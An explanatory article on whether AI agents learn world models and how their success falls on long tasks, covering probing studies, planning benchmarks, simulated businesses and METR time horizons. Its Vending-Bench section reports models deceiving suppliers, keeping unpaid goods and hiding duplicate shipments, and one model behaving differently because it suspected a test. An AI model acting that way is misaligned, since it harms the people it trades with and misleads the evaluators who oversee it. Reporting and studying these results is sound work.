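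The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of trips between pairs of places that were absent from its training data, but it handled detours very badly. When each turn had a 1% chance of being a forced detour, 69% of its routes stayed valid. Its training routes averaged about 40 turns, so roughly two-thirds of routes would have had no detour. That is close to the share that stayed valid, which suggests that a single forced turn was usually enough to make a route invalid.

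The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by the directions from the random-walk network. It contained streets with physically impossible orientations and others that would need flyovers. For comparison, they took correct routes and changed turns at random, at the same rate as the network made errors. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors can't explain the strange streets.

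Yet this network still reached its destination on 97% of trips when the researchers replaced half its turns. Its compression score also depends on the probability below which a turn counts as forbidden, which the researchers set at 1%. At 0.01%, compression rises to 79% and the network still finds 97% of the true boundary. "Incoherent" is therefore too strong for this network, although it fits the one trained on shortest routes, which found no more than 29% of the boundary at any cut-off the researchers tried.

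Training data made a similar difference in Othello. Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 98% on compression, while a version trained on championship games scored zero. Replacing 1% of the championship version's moves reduced the share of valid games from 100% to 66%. Good players and efficient drivers visit only a small part of their world, so a network can predict what they do without learning what happens elsewhere. The text that language models learn from is also mostly purposeful, but it covers far more situations.

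Vafa and colleagues tested language models with a puzzle about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating. In a compression test, they gave it two different sets of clues that left the same arrangements open, and checked whether it judged the same further clues to be possible after each. GPT-4 passed for only 21% of the states, where a state is the set of arrangements still open. The models could reason in writing before they answered, but the highest score was 53%, from Qwen 1.5 110B.

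### Planetary orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler predicted the paths of planets from geometric patterns without knowing the law behind them. Isaac Newton later found a law of gravity that explained those patterns and applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's law.

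Their method, the inductive bias probe, tests how a network generalises from a small amount of new data. The researchers train the network further on many small tasks whose answers depend only on the state. For the three-bed ward, a task might label a history "red" if it leaves one patient in the ward and "blue" if it leaves two. After training on "A is red", a network with the right world model should also label "A, A, D" red. Across many such tasks, it should also tend to give different labels to histories that lead to different states.

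The team trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). The inductive bias probe gave poor results, however, so the researchers trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives this as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

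where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between planet and sun, and $G$ is a constant. A program then searched for a simple formula that fitted the network's predictions. On five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which leaves out distance entirely. The search always returns some formula, so this result doesn't mean that the network followed that strange law. It does mean that the predictions didn't follow Newton's. When a simple method with access to the true state made the predictions instead, the search recovered the correct law all five times.

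The Othello results suggest that such networks learn which moves are legal rather than the full state of the board. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that allowed exactly the right set of next moves. Networks tended to treat positions with the same legal moves as the same position. On the inductive bias probe, a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) was no better at treating identical boards alike after training on Othello games than before, with scores of 0.70 and 0.71 out of 1.

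The Othello training still helped with a new task. A network trained on Othello learned to report which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% for the same kind of network without that training. So it had learned a good deal about the board, even though it had not organised that knowledge around complete board positions.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small version of the orbit test on three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's position at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. The prompt described the orbit but didn't say that these values were forces. The masses within a solar system are constant, so ten values should be enough to find the pattern, but most predictions across the five systems tested were poor. Models like these can state Newton's law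 when asked, but here they had to recognise that it applied to unlabelled numbers.

### An opponent that looks for gaps

Forced detours find gaps in a world model partly by luck. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for such gaps deliberately in 24 chess networks. An attacking program played white, always choosing the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply from the network. They call a network sound if it never replies to a legal sequence of moves with an illegal one, and none of the 24 was sound.

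On ordinary test games, the networks with the largest training sets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. At the lowest of those rates, if errors occurred at random, about one in six games with 75 replies would contain an illegal one. Yet the attacker forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a network that had learned from 10 million random games. Even a very low average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how a system will behave when it is steered towards its weak points.

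In familiar positions, a network trained on 16 million human games seemed more robust, failing in just under 40% of games. When each game instead began with 30 random legal moves by each player, the attacker succeeded 86% of the time. The network trained on random games did worse against the attacker than the one trained on human games, which qualifies the lesson from the taxi networks.

Balogh and Jelasity also found that in most of the networks, the board a probe could read had little effect on the next move. Attacks meant to confuse the probe were weak, and extra training to report the board barely helped. These results may conflict less with the Othello edits than they seem to, because the chess study probed only the final layer, while Nanda and colleagues edited every layer.

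### A proof that some agents need a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its world works.

Their theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. The probabilities of what each action leads to never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a list of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists, and its depth $n$ is the length of the longest list. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Let $P$ be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ with an error of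 at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose that a robot's attempts to open a certain door succeed 70% of the time. A researcher asks it to choose one of two goals:

- Press the left button, then try the door 100 times and succeed at most $r$ times.
- Press the right button, then try the door 100 times and succeed more than $r$ times.

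A competent robot presses the right button if $r$ is 50, because more than 50 successes are almost certain, and the left button if $r$ is 90. The robot's choice switches near 70 as the researcher raises $r$, which reveals the probability of success before the robot touches the door. The same procedure works for every action in every state, so the researcher can recover the whole transition function from the agent's choices.

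In this example the goals have a depth of 201, and the bound is 4.6 percentage points for a perfect agent and 6.5 points for one with $\delta = 0.5$. Because the error shrinks with the square root of depth, goals must be about four times as deep to halve it. An agent therefore needs a more accurate world model for long tasks than for short ones. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action needs no such model, since it only has to know which action is best.

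The bound is too loose to be informative about rare events. If an action goes wrong once in 1,000 times, the permitted error at depth 201 is about 3 in 1,000, even for a perfect agent. Such an agent could treat the failure as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes irreversible harm such as a patient's death. Rare events and irreversible harm are two of the main concerns in critical applications.

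The theorem's $\delta$ describes an agent's worst goal, so an agent with an average success rate of 90% doesn't necessarily have $\delta = 0.1$. If the agent always fails at even one of the goals that the proof uses, $\delta$ is 1 and the theorem gives no useful bound. Richens and colleagues tested agents that failed completely at some goals in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The researchers could still recover a world model with a low average error. This is encouraging, but it comes from one small world, and a low average can hide large errors in particular states. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan.

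*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, as language models do, provided $\delta$ is below one half. The result also holds when the agent observes only part of its world. But the goals in this version have no deadline, so after its first choice the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random, and it may reach a goal without any sign that it has done so. Delay is nearly always a disadvantage in an operating theatre, and Cifuentes notes that a penalty for delay might make the result false.

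### Whether these results apply to frontier models

One reply to the critical experiments is that they mostly tested small networks. The taxi, orbit and chess networks had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and each learned from a single kind of sequence. Frontier models learn from text about almost everything, including rule books and street maps. They can also write down the state as they reason and reread it later, so they don't have to keep all of it in their activations. The newest language models in these experiments date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

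This reply is partly convincing, because familiar patterns alone do not easily explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on long planning problems with meaningless names. But those prompts stated every rule, while the small networks had to infer the rules from examples. Applying a written world model is easier than discovering one, and an AI agent in a hospital would have to do both, because some of the hospital's rules are in a manual and others are habits that staff have never recorded. The results on small networks are more relevant to the unrecorded rules.

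Another reply is that a partial model may be enough. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* points out that a model need only capture the properties that matter for its purpose. A patchwork of heuristics can be very useful, as the taxi network's shortest routes show. But the purpose can change without warning, such as when a road closes or an emergency arrives. A model that doesn't distinguish one patient in the ward from two will correctly accept the next patient, but an ambulance crew can't use it to find out whether there is room for two more. Developers can test for this by forcing unusual but legal events on an agent, as the taxi researchers did, and measuring how well it continues.

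## Predicting what an action does and keeping track of the result

An agent needs to know the current state of its world as well as the rules. It repeatedly predicts what an action will do, takes the action, reads the result, corrects its record of the state, and uses that record to make the next decision. Errors can enter at any of these steps, but those that reach the record do the most lasting damage because every later decision starts from it.

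### A missed update in a stockroom

Suppose an agent keeps a hospital ward supplied with sterile dressing packs. The ward uses 10 a day, so the agent subtracts 10 a day from its stock record. When the record falls to 30, it orders 50 more, which arrive three mornings later. On day 4 the supplier emails to cancel an order due that morning. The agent overlooks the email and records a delivery.

| End of day | Agent's record | Packs on the shelf | Event |
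|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | Agent orders 50 packs |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | |
| 4 | 50 | 0 | Supplier cancels, agent records a delivery |
| 5 | 40 | 0 | First day without packs |
| 6 | 30 | 0 | Agent orders 50 packs |
| 8 | 10 | 0 | Fourth day without packs |
| 9 | 50 | 40 | New order arrives |

After day 4 the agent follows its ordering rule exactly, but the ward still goes four days without dressings. If the agent had read the email and reordered at once, the gap would have lasted two days. The record also stays wrong after the shortage ends. It is still 10 too high on day 9, so the agent will place its next order a day late and use up the one day of spare stock the rule was meant to leave. Only a count of the shelf, or a message from a nurse that the agent acts on, would correct the record.

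### Predicting the next state

*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) splits planning into eight small tasks, with 130 questions for each across 13 planning domains. The model must produce its own answer, which a program checks. Six of the tasks appear below, with answers for the delivery problem in which a truck starts in Paris and a parcel in Lyon. The scores for GPT-4o and o1-preview come from Kokel and colleagues, and those for the newer Qwen3.5-27B from Huang and colleagues.

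| Task | Example of a correct answer | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every action possible now | Drive to Lyon, drive to Lille | 25% | 44% | 39% |
| List what an action makes true and false | After driving to Lyon, the truck is in Lyon and not in Paris | 78% | 89% | 76% |
| Name a fact that can never become true | A direct road joins Lyon and Lille | 32% | 66% | 57% |
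| Name an action that can never become possible | Drive from Lyon to Lille | 1% | 12% | 7% |
| Find the first impossible step in a plan | Step 3 of Plan B | 62% | 26% | 93% |
| Name a fact that every successful plan must make true | The truck is in Lyon | 29% | 56% | 54% |

GPT-4o and o1-preview were best at predicting the effects of a single action, and Qwen3.5-27B was best at finding the first impossible step. But even o1-preview made mistakes in the planetary rover domain. It failed to predict that taking a picture leaves the camera uncalibrated, and it wrongly predicted that transmitting rock data would empty the rover's store. An agent that missed side effects in this way would book a surgery correctly but fail to account for the recovery bed it also takes.

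Some of the low scores are less alarming than they look. A list of possible actions scored zero if it omitted one or included a wrong one. With partial credit, o1-preview would have scored 57% instead of 44%. When o1-preview misplaced the first impossible step, it was off by one position in 86% of cases, which looks more like miscounting than misunderstanding. Kokel and colleagues also capped most answers at 1,000 tokens, a tight limit for models that reason at length before they answer.

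The models' weakness at working out which actions can never happen is harder to explain away. Nine of o1-preview's 16 correct answers about impossible actions were "None", for problems in which every action was reachable. Answer options raise the models' scores a great deal, but they also overstate their ability. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, accuracy on this task was 63% with true-or-false questions, where guessing gives 50%, and about 3% when the models had to name an action themselves. An agent at work rarely gets a list of options, so it has to notice for itself that using the last recovery bed now will make a later operation impossible.

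Huang and colleagues also found that a model's activations may contain the right information without the model using it. They trained a linear probe on the activations of Qwen3.5 models to predict whether a proposed answer was valid, and compared the probe's predictions with the models' stated judgements. For the effects of actions, the probe was correct 88% of the time. In 45% of cases, the probe was correct while the model's stated judgement was wrong.

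Neither study tested a leading proprietary model from 2026. A model that mispredicted one action in ten almost certainly couldn't have produced GPT-5's valid 1,729-step elevator plan, so the best systems must track the effects of actions with far more than 89% accuracy, at least in repetitive domains. They may still be weak at reachability, which producing a valid plan doesn't test.

### Language models as simulators

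Some developers use a language model to simulate the environment. An agent sends it an action, such as a command to a shop's website, and the model predicts what the real system would return. This lets developers train agents cheaply and without risk to real systems. It also tests prediction over many steps, because each generated reply becomes part of the history the model uses to predict the next one.

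Models do this poorly if developers only describe the job in a prompt. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a 2026 survey of such simulators, describes a test on text games in which even strong models were only modestly accurate at predicting the exact next state when something non-trivial changed. They had difficulty with arithmetic and with changes that happen whether or not the agent acts. In the stockroom, the ward's daily use of packs is a change of this second kind.

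Training on recorded interactions helps models predict what an action does. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) used 239,403 trajectories from nine environments to train models that fill in missing words in any order rather than from left to right. In the first five steps of a run, 96.8% of their replies passed checks on the state, compared with 96.1% for ordinary language models. After step 25, these rates fell to 91.7% and 89.4%. The decline is slow, but roughly one reply in ten failed in the late steps, and an agent trained in such a simulator would learn from those errors too.

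Late steps may also be harder in themselves, for instance because more objects are in play. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) separates this difficulty from the effect of predicting further ahead. The model predicts the same observation from one step before it, then from several steps before it, with the intervening actions given each time. Because the target doesn't change, any loss of accuracy comes only from predicting further ahead.

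How far a simulation drifts depends heavily on the environment it simulates. *From Word to World* (2025) found that trained simulators stayed consistent over long runs in well-structured environments but drifted in open-ended ones, where a search could return almost anything. Starting a run from real search results raised consistency from 56% to nearly 100%. A shelf count helps the stockroom agent in the same way, by replacing a chain of guesses with one real observation.

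World models that generate video have a similar problem, but it is harder to score. Testers can check a text simulator's claim that 40 packs remain, but a video of a shelf can look convincing without giving them a number to check. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) therefore calls for models that also output named objects and physical quantities, so that testers can check whether these agree with the picture throughout a run. It also notes that researchers have no common protocol for comparing drift between such models. Where the true physics is known, testers can measure the error directly. *SmallWorlds* (2025) did this for several learned models and found that the error of one, MoSim, started low but grew exponentially, probably because MoSim computes each state only from the one just before. In a task with a spinning object, error fell instead, most likely because the object came to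 rest and left little to predict.

### Finding out the rules by experiment

In most of these tests, the model gets the rules or a large set of examples. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can work out the rules for themselves. In its protocol, WorldTest, the agent first explores an unfamiliar world with no goal, score or time limit, and may reset the world to its starting state. It then faces a challenge in an altered version of that world.

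AutumnBench applies this protocol to 43 small grid worlds, some like arcade games and others like plant growth or sandcastles. Each world has three challenges, for a total of 129. The agent has to fill in a hidden part of the final picture, reach a given arrangement, and spot when one of the rules changes.

People beat all five models, which included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, in every world and on every kind of challenge. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because the "human" score is the 80th percentile of 20 participants' results on each problem, while each model had a single attempt. The models are also from 2025. More computing power might not have closed the gap, since average scores rose steadily with model cost in only 25 of the 43 worlds.

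How the models explored is more informative than their scores. Resets and deliberate waiting each made up about an eighth of people's distinct actions, and people tended to repeat a similar sequence after a reset, as an experimenter would. For every model, resets and waiting together made up less than 7%, and Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 worlds. An agent in a hospital cannot reset its environment, so it depends more on revising its beliefs, the other skill that Warrier and colleagues found lacking. Some models recognised that new observations contradicted the rules they had inferred but kept predicting from the old rules. The stockroom agent would make the same mistake if it read a nurse's complaint about empty shelves and still trusted its record of 50 packs.

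### What context, summaries and notes each lose

An agent can carry its record of the state in three main ways, and most harnesses combine them.

The simplest way to keep track of results is to keep the whole history in the context. Nothing disappears until the history outgrows the context window, the limit on the model's input. But a model that can take in a long text may still use it badly. Chroma, a database company, points out that the usual long-context test, finding one sentence planted in a long document, mostly requires matching words. To find a cancellation email that matters, a model has to connect it to the entry it contradicts elsewhere.

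*Lost in the Maze* reports that web-search agents accumulate long, noisy material until they hit a limit or stop early, and it proposes summarising the trajectory at intervals to keep the context short. But the model has to decide what to leave out of a summary before it knows what will matter. Chen and colleagues therefore describe discarding intermediate state as a risk to correctness. If the stockroom agent mistakenly writes "day 4: 50 packs delivered" in a summary and the harness then removes the email, nothing left in the agent's context can reveal the error.

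The agent can also write notes to a file or database outside the model, which can hold far more than any context window. But a note is only as accurate as the agent's information when it wrote it, and the agent has to remember to check the note and to update it when the world changes. If the agent records a delivery that never happened, the error stays in the file until something corrects it. External memory works best when something other than the agent updates it, such as a scanner at the stockroom door.

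These remedies can also interfere with each other. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes software agents that, late in long conversations, reread files they had already processed, repeated failed tool calls, and wrote redundant summaries that filled the context further.

### Losing the place in a long job

*Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) isolates the bookkeeping part of long work by making every step easy. The model reads a record, makes a simple change, writes the result and moves on to the next, for hundreds or thousands of records. The four tasks are doing sums, sorting short lists of identifiers, looking up words in a dictionary and rearranging tables. The documents, 1,440 per model, vary in the difficulty of each record, the layout of the input and the total length, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens of input and output combined.

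The share of correct records, averaged over seven open-weight models, fell by 62.8% between the shortest and longest documents. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 90.9% to 55.4%. A company reconciling invoices needs every line to be right. DeepSeek got every line right in 41 of the 240 longest documents (17.1%), Qwen3.5 122B did so in 11, and four of the seven models did so in none.

The models mostly understood the task but lost track of where they were in it. In the sorting task, they often wrote a correctly sorted list of the wrong identifiers. Removing the line numbers from the input reduced accuracy at the greatest length by 64.3% in sorting and 66.4% in dictionary lookup, but by only 16.2% in arithmetic. Part of that loss comes from the scoring, since without line numbers one skipped line puts every later answer out of position. However, a skipped line would cause the same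 problem in a real ledger without line numbers.

Willette and colleagues tested the models under harsh conditions, telling them not to think before answering and giving them no tools. A current agent asked to sort 2,000 lists would write a short program and make no such errors. The researchers also left out closed models, which in pilot runs often declined the job, stopped early or asked for clarification. The result is more relevant to work that no program can do, such as reading 2,000 referral letters and judging the urgency of each. For such work, the researchers advise giving every item a stable number, saving results in batches and splitting the job into small pieces.

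Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, tested how well agents remembered an earlier task on live websites. They split each of 56 web tasks in two, so that the second half depended on the first. For example, an agent might first look for hotels near a certain airport, and later have to find restaurants "near that airport". Between the halves, the researchers inserted records of unrelated browsing until the history was 25,000 to 150,000 tokens long.

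With no other tasks inserted into the history, the four models succeeded 40% to 50% of the time. In long histories, the weakest fell below 10%. GPT-4.1 dropped from 44.4% to 2.7% at 150,000 tokens, while o4-mini, which reasons before it acts, dropped from 46.2% to 21.2%. In many runs, the agent repeated a useless action until it ran out of steps. In others, it continued with the last inserted task, and in one case it concluded that it had finished its job because the inserted task was complete.

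Length was probably not the only cause. The inserted browsing also left the agent on an unrelated website, so it had to work out where to go, which it didn't have to do in runs without insertions. GPT-4.1 failed to get back to the right site in 72% of its runs. In 37% of its runs, o4-mini reached the right site but still failed the task. Adding a step in which the model summarised the relevant history before acting modestly helped three of the four models. All four are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents, but the experiment would be easy to repeat on them.

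### Running a simulated business

*Vending-Bench* (2025) tests all parts of the loop in one long task. An agent runs a simulated vending machine: it orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each job is simple, but doing them all consistently for months is hard. In early 2025, Andon Labs, the company that created the test, found very uneven results. The best models had some impressive runs, but other runs failed. According to the technology news site The Decoder, in a typical failure the agent misjudged its situation, for example by treating an order as delivered when it had not arrived, and then got stuck in a loop or gave up. This happened regardless of the size of the model's context window.

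The successor, Vending-Bench 2, starts the agent with $500 and runs for a simulated year. It adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. A run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other agent benchmarks on a slide by Andon Labs' Lukas Petersson (AI Engineer, 2026). The leaderboard on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* page gives each model's average over five runs and a margin.

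| Model | Average final balance | Reported margin | Smallest possible margin if one run had ended with $0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ±$1,074 | ±$3,879 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ±$2,094 | ±$2,795 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ±$1,181 | ±$2,734 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ±$1,338 | ±$2,405 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | ±$1,604 | ±$2,262 |

The last column follows from the reported averages and margins. If one run in five ends with nothing, the standard error is at least a quarter of the average. Every reported margin is below that level, so none of these models had a run that collapsed completely. That is a real change since early 2025, but each model had only five runs, and a model that collapsed one time in five would still complete five runs without a collapse about a third of the time.

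Newer models do not always earn more. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported averages over six runs of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 earned less than the older Opus 5, but the difference is smaller than Opus 5's margin of error, so it may be chance. The main faults in the report were deception of suppliers, by all three models, rather than lapses of memory. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments, which an agent can identify only if it keeps fairly good records.

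Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November, for a different reason. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, cites a post by Andon Labs saying that the model suspected throughout the year that it was in a test. It recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product had a set price sensitivity and base level of sales. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for test questions, placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices, and bargained weakly. The model was right that it was in a test, and it knew more about the rules than its rivals were supposed to, but it still did worse. An accurate belief about the world is therefore of little use to an agent that draws the wrong policy from it.

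Andon Labs estimates that a strong strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times GPT-6 Astra's average, but this figure is calculated and nobody has achieved it. *MerchantBench* offers a firmer comparison because it includes results from human participants. It simulates a year of running an online shop, order by order, with 98,843 real product records and consequences that often arrive long after the decision. Across 48 runs with eight models, the best combination of model and harness ended with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets.

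A final balance can't show how much of this gap comes from losing track and how much from timid pricing or poor bargaining. But the simulator records the true stock and every outstanding order at each moment. Testers could have the agent report both once a simulated week and count the differences from the simulator's record, which would measure directly how often the agent's record is wrong and how long each error lasts. The best models no longer collapse in the few runs that Andon Labs has published, but nobody has yet shown that they have stopped making the small record-keeping errors that started the early collapses.

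## How success falls as tasks get longer

If an agent makes a record-keeping error once in a thousand turns, a short test will probably miss it. Over a simulated business year of 2,000 turns, the error should occur about twice. Most arguments about whether AI systems can handle long tasks start from this arithmetic, and much of the disagreement is about the factors it leaves out.

### The compounding law

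Suppose a task has $n$ steps, an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and one wrong step ruins the whole task. The chance of getting the first two steps right is $p \times p$. Every further step multiplies the result by $p$ again, so

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

| Number of steps | 99% right per step | 99.9% right per step | 99.99% right per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
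| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.005% | 36.8% |
| Longest task with at least even odds | 68 steps | 692 steps | 6,931 steps |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete a 100-step rescheduling of a hospital's operating rooms without an error only a little more than a third of the time.

In 2023, Yann LeCun used this law to argue that language models are unsuited to long outputs. A model writes one token at a time, and if each token has a fixed chance of introducing an error, the chance that the whole answer is right falls exponentially with length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) note in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that such arguments assume the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the model never corrects itself.

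Agents can correct their own errors, as reasoning models routinely do when they abandon a line of thought and start again. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong but catches and fixes nine out of ten of those errors before they do harm. Only one step in a thousand then ruins the task, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. To have a 50% chance of completing a plan as long as GPT-5's 1,729-step elevator plan, a model has to get about 99.96% of its steps right after any corrections.

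Self-correction weakens LeCun's conclusion, but if some fixed share of errors can't be repaired, success still falls exponentially, only more slowly. Self-correction also helps less when actions are irreversible, since an agent can rewrite a faulty program but can't take back a drug that a nurse has already given.

The law also underestimates success when errors cluster in some runs. If half of an agent's runs contain no errors and the other half have a 2% error rate at each step, the average error rate is still 1%, but the agent completes 57% of its 100-step tasks instead of the 37% the law predicts. The average error rate per step is therefore not enough to predict how often an agent will complete long tasks.

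Sinha and colleagues point out that the law also has an optimistic side. Solving it for the length of task that a model completes with probability $s$ gives

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Raising $p$ from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on a single-step test, but lets a model handle tasks ten times as long. Short tests can therefore make progress seem to have nearly stopped while the length of task that models can handle is still growing quickly, which is the "illusion" in the paper's title.

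### Carrying out a plan that the model already has

An agent can fail at a long task because it chose a bad plan or because it carried out a good plan badly. Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate the second problem. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "chair" is 12 and "plant" is −40, the correct totals after two turns are 12 and −28. The model didn't have to plan or know any outside facts.

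Almost all the models handled the first turn nearly perfectly. But when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, although the smaller ones could already do each step.

The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the runs went on, contrary to the assumption of a constant error rate. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the drop was not simply due to wrong totals carried over from earlier turns.

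To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, so the length of the context explains part of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors increased, an effect they call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training teaches a model to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a history full of errors is another error.

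Making the models larger didn't remove self-conditioning, but letting them reason before answering did. Reasoning also let models do many more steps within a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, couldn't complete even four steps, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. These were the leading models of 2025, and the task was far simpler than office work. The experiment is strong evidence that a model's own mistakes can make further mistakes more likely, but weaker evidence that the best current agents still have this problem.

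The same distinction between planning and execution helps clarify an older dispute. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Apple researchers tested ordinary and reasoning models on puzzles that could be made steadily larger, for instance by adding disks or blocks. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on small puzzles, and reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, neither solved any. The researchers took this as evidence of a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning.

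*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human co-author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, replied that some answers exceeded the models' output limits, that some puzzles had no solution, and that a long solution isn't necessarily hard. Sinha and colleagues add that the models followed the correct plan for many steps before they failed, which looks more like a failure of execution than of planning.

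The compounding law alone can produce such a collapse. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve the 8-disk puzzle (255 moves) 77% of the time and the 12-disk puzzle (4,095 moves) less than 2% of the time, with no change in its ability to reason. Researchers have since used models to complete more than a million moves of this puzzle without an error, by having several model calls vote on each move.

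### METR's time horizon

Counting steps works for puzzles but not for real jobs, because one agent might fix a program in ten steps and another in two hundred. METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, therefore measures tasks by how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human expert time, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time.

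The procedure starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each of which a program can score. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. Each agent then makes six independent attempts at every task. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's results:

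$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do a task, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve falls to 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them much faster. METR's testers start with no background knowledge of the project, so they are closer to new hires or freelancers than to experienced employees. An agent with a two-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do everything an experienced employee does in two hours. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks rather than a single thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel.

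The 50% success rate that defines a model's time horizon is an average over tasks on which the model's reliability varies widely. METR first measured GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is better for a user than an even chance on every task, provided the user can tell in advance which group a task belongs to.

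METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision, found that time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. The estimates vary with the tasks used. When METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and corrected some of the tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214 (95% interval 117 to 480). Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes (170 to 729). Only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more had measured human times, and the times for the rest were estimated.

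### Ord's half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord asked what kind of process could produce such curves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. This chance of failing in the next unit of work, given no failure so far, is called the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate is the compounding law with minutes in place of steps, and it gives

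$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon. Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule, so Ord calls $T_{50}$ the agent's half-life. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of any task squares the chance of success.

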